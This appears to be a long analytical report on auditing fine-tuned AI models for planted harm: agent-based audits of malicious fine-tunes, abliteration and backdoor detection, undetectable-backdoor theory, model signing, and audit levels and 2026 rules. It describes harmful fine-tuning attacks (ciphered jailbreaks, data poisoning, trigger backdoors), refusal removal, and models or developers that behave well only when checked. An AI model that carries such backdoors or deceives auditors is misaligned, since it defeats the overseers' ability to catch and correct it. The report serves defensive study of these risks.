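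The agent has six tools. It can read the dataset one example at a time, or have a smaller model go through all of it in batches and flag anything suspicious. It can ask the original model and the fine-tuned model the same question. It can run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or a tailored version in which it rewords the requests to suit the attack it suspects. It can also write and run Python code, which it uses mostly to encode questions and decode answers.

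Egler and colleagues took the idea from Anthropic's auditing game, but their auditor has the original model for comparison and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Two of the eight harmful fine-tunes comply with harmful requests when they receive particular instructions, and two do so in encoded text. One was trained on a large harmless dataset with 1% bad examples mixed in. Another was trained to write insecure software, which can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, and a variant does this only after a trigger. The last was trained on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. Such training can pass on that model's faults even though the numbers show no visible sign of them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

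The five harmless fine-tunes include some difficult cases. Two used general collections of instructions and answers, one used material about proteins and disease, and one used text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The fifth trained the model to write insecure code for teaching purposes. It is a good control for the insecure-code attack because the subject is similar but it doesn't cause the wider misbehaviour.

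OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. It flagged some text in the dataset where 1% of the examples were bad, but none of the bad examples.

### Why it helps to see the data

Egler and colleagues tried nine combinations of tools and audited every fine-tune 20 times with each. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless model, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

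| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, queries and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, queries and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
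| Dataset, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, queries, tailored test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, an agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of the harmful models, compared with 23.1% for an agent that could only read the dataset and 56.2% for one with all the tools.

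The dataset helps so much because the auditor can use it to work out what to ask. Many of the harmful models look fairly safe under ordinary questioning and misbehave only when the question fits the attack. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples written in it, then used it to ask both the original model and the fine-tuned one how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, which the agent decoded. Neither the data nor the model alone would have been such clear evidence, and a clinic with only the finished weights could not have run this audit.

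Reading a few examples is less useful when those examples look harmless. The agent found the 1% of bad data once it had a summary of the entire dataset. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent flagged the subliminal learning model, it often did so because the wording of the prompts made it suspect a different kind of attack.

### Why more tools did not always help

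Some of the results are odd. Letting the agent question the models as well as read the data reduced its detection rate from 23.1% to 20.3%. Adding the summary to the tailored test reduced the rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. The ability to run code seems unlikely to have made the agent 13 times as good at finding attacks.

The harmless models' scores are a better explanation. Egler and colleagues found that extra tools gave the harmful models higher and more consistent scores, but also raised the scores of some harmless ones. A 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless models. If two or three of those audits produce very high scores, the provider has to raise its threshold and loses most of its detections. When the provider allows five false alarms, the last three combinations of this kind have nearly the same detection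 rates (57.6%, 59.5% and 60.1%).

Some of the figures can't be simple counts, because 4.2% of the 160 audits of harmful models would be 6.7 audits. Egler and colleagues presumably interpolated between two thresholds, so small differences in the 1% column mean little.

The 56.2% also needs some caution because it is the best of nine results at that false positive rate, and Egler and colleagues chose the combination using the same 13 models they report it on. A provider that adopted this combination should expect to do somewhat worse on new attacks, even before customers adapt to it. By the measure in the last column, which doesn't depend on one threshold, the agent with all the tools did worse than the agent that only read the dataset.

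Combining several audits worked better than adding tools. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a fine-tune and gave the verdicts to a second agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score. Using only the dataset and model queries, this agent detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The advantage was smaller at a 5% false positive rate, where the second agent detected 55.8% and a single audit detected 40.4%. A single agent may fixate on a few examples, and its scores vary from one audit to the next, so reviewing ten audits can remove many of the errors.

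This approach is also affordable. An audit with these two tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120. Ten audits would cost around $10, plus whatever the second agent spends. There were no false positives on five harmless models, but the rate might not stay near zero across a provider's customers, whose data will be far more varied.

Detection also depends on which model runs the audit. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the harmful fine-tunes and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B raised few false alarms but was poor at eliciting harmful behavior from the harmful models. All three date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might do noticeably better.

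### Harmless customers and unsafe models

Some of the false positives weren't really mistakes. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or useful. With more ways to test a model, the agent also became better at noticing when ordinary instruction data had weakened its safeguards. In other cases the agent was wrong. For example, it gave the model trained on protein data a high score because it mistook the data for false medical information.

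Egler and colleagues label a fine-tune harmless if it didn't come from an attack, but the agent judges how the model behaves, so its verdict can differ from the label. The paper says the defender must not get in the way of legitimate customers, but it makes an exception for those whose fine-tuning has unintentionally made a model harmful. Yet the results count every flag on the five fine-tunes labeled harmless as a false positive.

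A provider has to decide whether the audit should identify customers who attacked it or models that are unsafe to host. A flag on the Kashmiri model is an error if the provider is looking for attackers, perhaps to close their accounts, but may be correct if it is looking for unsafe models. The 1% false positive rate applies to the search for attackers. Nobody can calculate the rate for unsafe models from the published figures, because that would require a separate judgement of how unsafe each non-malicious fine-tune had made its model.

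Even that judgement would be difficult because, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge, a strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model. A harmful answer therefore proves little if the auditor had to work hard for it. If the original model is just as easy to jailbreak, the customer's data probably didn't cause the harmful answer.

### What providers say they check

OpenAI and Microsoft both publish descriptions of their checks on fine-tuned models. Neither company names an adversary in them, or gives a detection rate.

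According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own tests.

*Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a Microsoft guide from when GPT-4 models were the company's most advanced ones for fine-tuning, describes two checks. The first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers can't change the thresholds. In a newer account of how it handles customers' data, Microsoft says it still evaluates fine-tuned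 models but records only whether each one was deployable. A later investigator couldn't tell from that record how narrowly a model had passed.

Google and Amazon have offered fine-tuning too, and the practice of these two companies is no guide to theirs.

The documented tests are closest to the standard test in Egler and colleagues' experiments. An agent with only that test detected 19.4% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate. All eight harmful fine-tunes had already got through OpenAI's defences. Egler and colleagues were looking for attacks that evade those defences, so the defences may still stop cruder ones. The agent's 56.2% detection rate is for attacks that existing checks had missed, so an auditing agent would add to those checks rather than repeat them.

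*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that checks which judge each training example or query separately are fundamentally limited in what they can prevent. This is a good argument for giving an auditor the whole dataset and both models, as Egler and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that their agent would catch the attacks that such checks miss.

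These checks can wrongly block harmless customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Ayala (2025) describes a job that failed because the "responsible AI" screen found violence in 70 places. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. Its permission to change the content filters on deployed models didn't cover the check on training data. On OpenAI's forum, the customer who posted *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had repeated an old job with the same data and settings, but the model, which had once passed, now failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Two complaints can't show how common such errors are, but a false positive rate should count errors like these.

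OpenAI will soon have fewer new fine-tunes to check because it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a model in daily use may not have been checked since an earlier year.

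### Beyond a single job

Egler and colleagues assess one fine-tuning job at a time and assume that the model was harmless when the job began. But OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned. The starting model for the second job is then the customer's own earlier fine-tune, which the provider cannot assume is harmless. The provider can avoid this problem by comparing the latest version with the base model it released and by auditing the data from all the jobs together.

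This depends on the provider still having the data. Microsoft lets customers delete their uploaded training files and doesn't keep a copy for its safety evaluation. A provider that audits immediately after training has everything that Egler and colleagues assume. If it audits again a year later, it may have only the two models. The agent did worst when it could only query them.

A single fine-tuning job can also produce several models. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each of the last three passes through the data, and customers can use any of them. Microsoft keeps the last three too, and if a customer pauses a job, Microsoft completes its safety evaluations before the resulting checkpoint can be deployed. Since an audit result describes one checkpoint, the provider needs a separate result for each one it makes available.

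The threat model also doesn't cover customers who try again after failing an audit. Providers tell customers which categories the model failed so that honest ones know what to fix, but a dishonest customer gets the same information. Repeated attempts also give a harmful model more chances to pass, which a detection rate for single audits doesn't reflect.

Egler and colleagues leave monitoring during use to future work, though they expect it might improve results. Monitoring suits this threat model because a customer who tuned a model for misuse has to send it harmful requests at some point, and the provider hosts the model, so it can watch for them. Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they pass through its service and looks for recurring signs of abuse. It may then select a sample for review, first by AI and if necessary by authorised employees. Customers can apply to have conversation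 storage and human review turned off, though Microsoft may still review their conversations automatically. The audit before deployment matters more for customers with human review turned off, because no employee will read the conversations that might show the audit was wrong.

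## What can an audit show when the adversary hands over the weights?

An auditor who receives finished weights from a suspect doesn't know how they were trained. Suppose a clinic is auditing a fine-tuned model from its supplier. Even if the supplier hands over its training data, the clinic can't confirm that the supplier used that data and nothing else. Every weight and activation the clinic measures also depends on numbers the supplier could have chosen.

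### The same answers from different weights

Two neural network checkpoints can give identical answers to every question even though their weights and activations differ. Similarly, the formulas (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 always give the same value, although they contain different numbers and lead to different intermediate results.

A behavioural test depends only on the model's answers, but probes, introspection adapters and comparisons of weights also depend on how the weights are written down. Auditors calibrate these tools on models trained in the ordinary way, and a supplier need not deliver the weights in the form that training left them. Merrill and Medley's finding about introspection adapters gives the clinic reason to distrust any tool that relies on a model's internals until someone has tested it against a hostile supplier.

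When the adversary supplies the weights, the main reason for distrust is that a clean result may be wrong. An adversary who wants the model to pass has no reason to make a tool flag it, so a flag is still evidence of a problem, though it can be a false alarm, as in any audit.

### An audit for missing refusals

Gabriel Hurtado's *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* shows how much an auditor can learn from weights that a stranger has published. "Abliteration" means editing a model's weights so it stops refusing harmful requests. People publish these "uncensored" versions within days of a major model's release, and a platform may want to identify them before hosting them.

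Hurtado combines two measurements, both of which compare the candidate with a trusted reference, usually its base model. One is the activation gap. The auditor gives the reference 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and finds, at each layer, the direction *r* in which its activations differ most clearly between the two kinds. The auditor then measures how far apart the two kinds lie along *r* in each model:

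gap(*M*) = average over the middle layers of (mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests) · *r*

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

If the candidate still distinguishes harmful requests as the reference does, ρ is near 1. It falls towards 0 as the refusal mechanism disappears.

The other measurement uses the difference between the two models' weights. The auditor splits it into patterns of sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, as the model-diffing tool does, and calculates how much of the change in each block lies in the largest:

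*E*₁ = average over the blocks of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A block whose patterns have sizes 3, 1 and 1 contributes 9/11, or 0.82. Abliteration usually makes one concentrated change, so it produces a high *E*₁. Some harmless edits also produce a high *E*₁, as does training that strengthens refusals. The weight measurement catches alterations that the activation gap misses, but the activation gap helps show whether the change concerned refusals.

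To combine them, Hurtado rescales each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, an operation written *z*, and adds the results:

*s* = *z*(−ρ) + *z*(*E*₁)

The test set contained 57 altered checkpoints, which a separate safety model had confirmed would comply with harmful requests, and 37 harmless ones. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen altered checkpoint had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The activation gap alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and the weight measurement alone had 0.90.

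A platform also needs a threshold and evidence that it works on unfamiliar models. Hurtado set the threshold using all but one model family, tested it on the remaining family, and repeated this for each family. The detection rate was 90% and the false positive rate 11%, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models correctly passed) of 0.89. The abstract gives four misses among the 57 harmful models in this test, but that matches the 93% detection rate on familiar families, whereas a 90% rate implies about six misses.

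Hurtado's false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 37 harmless models, and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%. Suppose the rate is 11% and one upload in 20 is abliterated. Out of 1,000 uploads, the platform would flag about 45 of the 50 abliterated models and 105 of the 950 harmless ones, so about seven in ten flags would be false alarms. Hurtado sensibly recommends that a flag lead to manual review instead of automatic rejection. The false positive rate could also be higher in practice because none of the 37 models had strengthened refusals.

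Most makers of the altered models were not hiding anything, since people tend to advertise uncensored models as uncensored. The 90% is therefore an average over adversaries who made little effort to pass an audit. Hurtado reports that the audit fails against an adversary who controls the reference or prepares the weights with the audit in mind.

Hurtado concludes that the audit depends on an attested reference, whose origin the auditor can verify, and that a platform should reject any reference the uploader nominates. An honest mistake about the reference weakened the audit less. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the version from before instruction training instead of its true parent, *E*₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the alteration.

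The paper somewhat overstates how much the reference contributes to the activation gap's success on unfamiliar families. An earlier scan without a reference caught 35% of the altered models, with a false positive rate of 6%. A version of that scan with a reference caught 42%, with a false positive rate of 20%, while Hurtado's activation gap caught 83%, with a false positive rate of 27%. The last two both use a reference, so much of the improvement must come from how Hurtado calculates the score. Even a genuine reference doesn't protect the clinic from a supplier who designs the fine-tune to pass the scan.

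### A detector that knows one kind of bad model

A tool can also fail because the adversary made the model in an unfamiliar way, even if the adversary wasn't trying to evade the audit. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a small Llama model and trained classifiers to sort them using only their weights.

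Ten of the adapters were healthy. Paul made 14 harmful ones with DPO, rewarding the model for the worse answer in each pair instead of the better one. In eight of these the worse answer was the more harmful one, and in six it was the less helpful one. Another ten came from "steering", in which Paul worked out a direction in the model's activations and wrote it into the adapter without any training. (The other four were left over from an earlier experiment.)

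A classifier separated healthy adapters from bad ones with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 1.00, meaning that every bad adapter in the test scored higher than every healthy one. But when Paul trained a classifier on only the healthy and DPO adapters and applied it to the steered ones, the AUC was 0.00. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the classifier had learned a real difference, but it scored every steered adapter lower than every healthy one.

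Paul concludes that a monitor calibrated on DPO reliably flags only adapters made with DPO. Its failure on steered adapters came from the choice of calibration models, because a classifier whose training data included steered adapters separated them perfectly from the healthy ones. A supplier doesn't have to tell the clinic how it made a model, so the clinic can't be sure of choosing the right classifier.

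The study is weaker evidence than it appears. The steered adapters produced only incoherent text, so no supplier could sell them. According to Paul, the 0.00 means that every steered adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter, which doesn't show how the steered adapters ranked against the healthy ones. The tests used only two to five adapters of each kind, all for one base model.

The classifier could also have scored 1.00 by recognising the training method, because Paul made all ten healthy adapters by supervised fine-tuning and none of the harmful ones that way. *Who's the Evil Twin?* had a similar problem when only the bad model used LoRA. The two kinds of DPO adapter make a fairer comparison because they had the same training settings and differed only in their data. The classifier separated those perfectly too, but the test included only five adapters.

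### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better calibration would help with unfamiliar training methods, but there are theoretical limits on what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor undetectable if, for every test *T* that runs in a reasonable time,

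| P(*T* flags a backdoored model) − P(*T* flags an honest model) | ≈ 0

In other words, the detection rate is practically the same as the false positive rate, so a clean result tells the bank nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an adversary can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the auditor can only query it and secure digital signatures exist. Their proof for an auditor who has all the weights and the training data covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. It also assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The adversary in that proof uses the agreed data and training method and controls only the random numbers.

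*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some deep networks. Its backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs. The network must have a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses *n* inputs into *m*, and later layers that are limited in how sharply they respond to changes. Even with unlimited computing power, no test's detection rate can then exceed its false positive rate by more than roughly √(*m*/*n*). This limit is about 0.1 if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

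Neither proof covers an ordinary language model, because such a model learns its first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that extends to some language models, but they consider it far from practical, and it requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs. The theorems also concern only backdoors that someone activates with a secret key, so they don't guarantee that a model that nudges every tenth patient towards a drug would escape detection. They do rule out a tool that works on every model and against every supplier.

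### Ways around the limit

An auditor may not need to find the backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who only has to decide, when a particular input arrives, whether it is the trigger. They assume that the trigger is random and that the attacker can change the model's answers on at most a share ε of inputs. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best possible chance of being right is about

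max(½, 1 − *c* · *d* · ε)

Here *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the possible models are. The defence works when the attacker changes very few answers relative to that variety. When computing time is realistically limited, defence is still possible for any class of models that an efficient program can learn from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for the class of all programs of reasonable size. It isn't clear where trained language models fall between the two.

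Another approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose a program *P* adds numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two results. Each question now looks random, so it is unlikely to be one whose answer someone has corrupted on purpose. At least one of the three answers will be wrong no more than about 39% of the time, so the user can repeat the process and take the most common result.

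This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in a conversation between a clinic and its patients.

A recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), covers adversaries who control only the data. It studies backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. An attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and if training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

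Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed reply when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. The models followed an easy rule, which depended on one number in the list, with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

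This result supports treating data-side and weight-side adversaries separately, because all the known cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko lists use a route other than the training data, such as editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The proof also doesn't cover training inputs that an attacker has tailored to a secret key, which a customer of a fine-tuning API could upload. The clinic can benefit from the result only if it knows that its supplier did nothing to the weights except train them.

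### What a signature proves

The file alone can't show that, so the clinic needs outside evidence. Attestation is evidence that a checkpoint came from a particular source and that nobody has changed it since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the usual method. The producer calculates a cryptographic hash of each file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The recipient checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

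The paper distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, and each leaves a different question open.

| Claim | Example | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This checkpoint has this hash | Whether the checkpoint was already harmful |
| Provenance | We trained it from this base model on this data | Whether the signer is telling the truth, and whether the data is harmless |
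| Property | It scored 95% on this safety test | Whether the signer is telling the truth, and what the test missed |

A signature proves who made a claim. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and recommends that recipients decide whose claims to trust before they check any signature. If the clinic's supplier signs its patient-intake model, the signature confirms that the model came from the supplier the clinic suspects. This may help in a later dispute, because the supplier can't easily deny that it shipped that file. The base model publisher's signature is more useful to the audit, because it gives the clinic a reference that the supplier can't have altered.

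CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with it before publication, and advises recipients to verify it just before loading. Anyone who modifies the model has to sign the new version. Quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, produces a file that the original signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns this gap. Compression can also bring out harmful behaviour, as the survey by Li and colleagues noted.

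The tools for signing are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any size or format. An OpenSSF working group followed it with a common specification, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The software accepts several kinds of key, including certificates that producers issue to themselves. A self-issued certificate doesn't establish who its owner is, so the clinic would have to confirm that separately.

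NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the specification is also part of Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, but Kaggle's support for signatures doesn't show how many of its users sign their models.

Even unsigned records of lineage are often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. An auditor who wants to compare a fine-tune with its base would often have to identify the base first. Where the record does name a base, that may be only the uploader's unverified claim.

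Stronger evidence would cover how the model was trained. Protected hardware can sign a statement about the code it ran, which could in principle show that a particular program produced this checkpoint from a particular base model and dataset. That would rule out later edits to the weights, but the training data could still be harmful.

Mathematical proofs of correct training could do the same job without special hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof must also cover the random numbers, for instance by having the customer supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. Such proofs suit a customer who has chosen the training method and only needs someone else's computers, whereas the clinic wanted the supplier's expertise.

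### What the clinic can do

If the supplier will share its data and code, the clinic should train the model itself, using its own random numbers, and use that version. This turns the supplier into a data-side adversary and gives the clinic most of the provider's advantages, including the chance to audit the data. Retraining only as a check and then using the supplier's file would be less safe. Small differences between the two versions could come from different hardware or from deliberate changes, and the clinic would struggle to tell which. If the supplier refuses because its data is confidential or valuable, a third party that both sides trust could train the model and sign it.

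Attested lineage is an easier requirement for the supplier to accept, but how much it helps depends on who signs it. If an independent party ran the training and signs the lineage, the clinic can rule out later changes by the supplier. The supplier's own account of the training leaves the clinic relying on the supplier's honesty.

Behavioural testing needs no cooperation from the supplier, and it suits the clinic's worry fairly well. A supplier that wants to sell more drugs has to influence ordinary patients, so the behaviour can't be extremely rare. If the model nudges patients in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reviewers may not recognise a subtle nudge, so the clinic should also give the base model the same conversations and compare how often each model asks about the relevant symptoms. These tests would probably miss a backdoor triggered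 by a secret phrase.

Training the model a little more may not disable a hidden backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one kind survives further training. The clinic could also add random noise to the model's inputs, but this helps only if the clinic knows roughly how much the adversary will alter an input, and too much noise would make the model useless.

Restricting what the model may do works even if the clinic doesn't know what the supplier planted. The clinic could limit the model to questions that a doctor has approved and have staff read its summaries before anyone acts on them. A biased model could still choose some approved questions too often, so the clinic would need to keep counting how often it asks each one after deployment. If the supplier shares neither its data nor independent evidence of how the model was trained, restrictions and behavioural tests are the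 clinic's main protection, and a clean score from a tool that inspects the weights is no reason to relax them.

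## What changes when the developer or the model itself may deceive the auditor?

A clinic that distrusts its supplier can run the model on its own machines and restrict what the model does. An outside auditor usually can't, because the developer trained the model, stores it, serves it to the public and decides what the auditor may see. Even if the developer is honest, its model may mislead the auditor, because training can produce a model that tends to behave well only when someone is checking.

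### Is the audited model the one people use?

A developer that wants to pass an audit can give the auditor one model to test and serve everyone else a different one, without hiding anything inside either model. Fairness auditors face the same problem with platforms that change their answers for a regulator. The usual way to check a model host is to compare its service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model.

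That comparison works only if the auditor gets the same service as the public. Suppose a host sends everyone except the auditor to a substitute model, and mistakes a share *h* of the auditor's questions for ordinary traffic. The chance that at least one of *n* questions reaches the substitute is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 2%, 100 questions give the auditor an 87% chance of reaching the substitute at least once. If *h* is zero, a million questions give no chance at all. The auditor should therefore make the questions hard to recognise, for instance by sending them through ordinary customer accounts, before worrying about how many to ask. (One stray answer wouldn't prove much, because a single model's answers vary too.)

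Even an auditor who has the weights needs evidence, such as attestation from protected hardware, that the public service uses the same weights.

### How much honesty an audit assumes

A developer can also serve the right model but leave out some of the evidence about it. The January 2026 proposal for auditing the leading AI companies addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the auditor's confidence to access. The levels differ in what the auditor sees and what the auditor has to take on trust.

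| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a system, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Most of what the company says | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
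| AAL-3, high | All models' weights, training data, detailed logs and relevant internal messages, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little about the company | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

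Only AAL-4 is meant to hold against a well-funded company that takes every opportunity to cheat. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but by the proposal's own account, a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high.

The proposal nevertheless recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At either level, a company that lied could fool an auditor who did everything right. The recommendation is understandable because AAL-4 doesn't exist yet. The proposal says it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments begin soon. It also estimates, very roughly, that an audit at either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit. But someone who reads that a developer passed with "moderate assurance" may not realise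 that the auditor assumed the developer was honest.

The levels fit a whole company better than a single fine-tune. An AAL-3 auditor looks for hidden training by accounting for the company's computing power, which reveals undisclosed runs above an agreed size. The average fine-tune in Egler and colleagues' experiments cost $120, and a run that small could easily fall below any practical threshold. According to the proposal, auditors would detect relatively small hidden runs only at AAL-4.

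### What the laws and pledges of 2026 require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law.

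The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The clinic's supplier would almost certainly not qualify. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

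The bill addresses both kinds of deception. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires them to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But the audit provisions don't specify whether the auditor must be able to detect either kind. The ban on false statements gives developers a reason to be honest, but the state can enforce it only after someone discovers the lie. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying whose. Financial auditing standards cover fraud, but they weren't written for AI models.

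The White House accord of 29 September 2026 specifies even less. Its signatories, who include the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording suits a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, but it doesn't cover one whose controls work as it intends and do less than it tells the public. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

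Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. This access is generous but falls short of AAL-3, under which the auditor may examine any area of concern.

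Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one group needs approval to publish anything. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

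OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research (which specialises in AI deception), Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR will study one large training run, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

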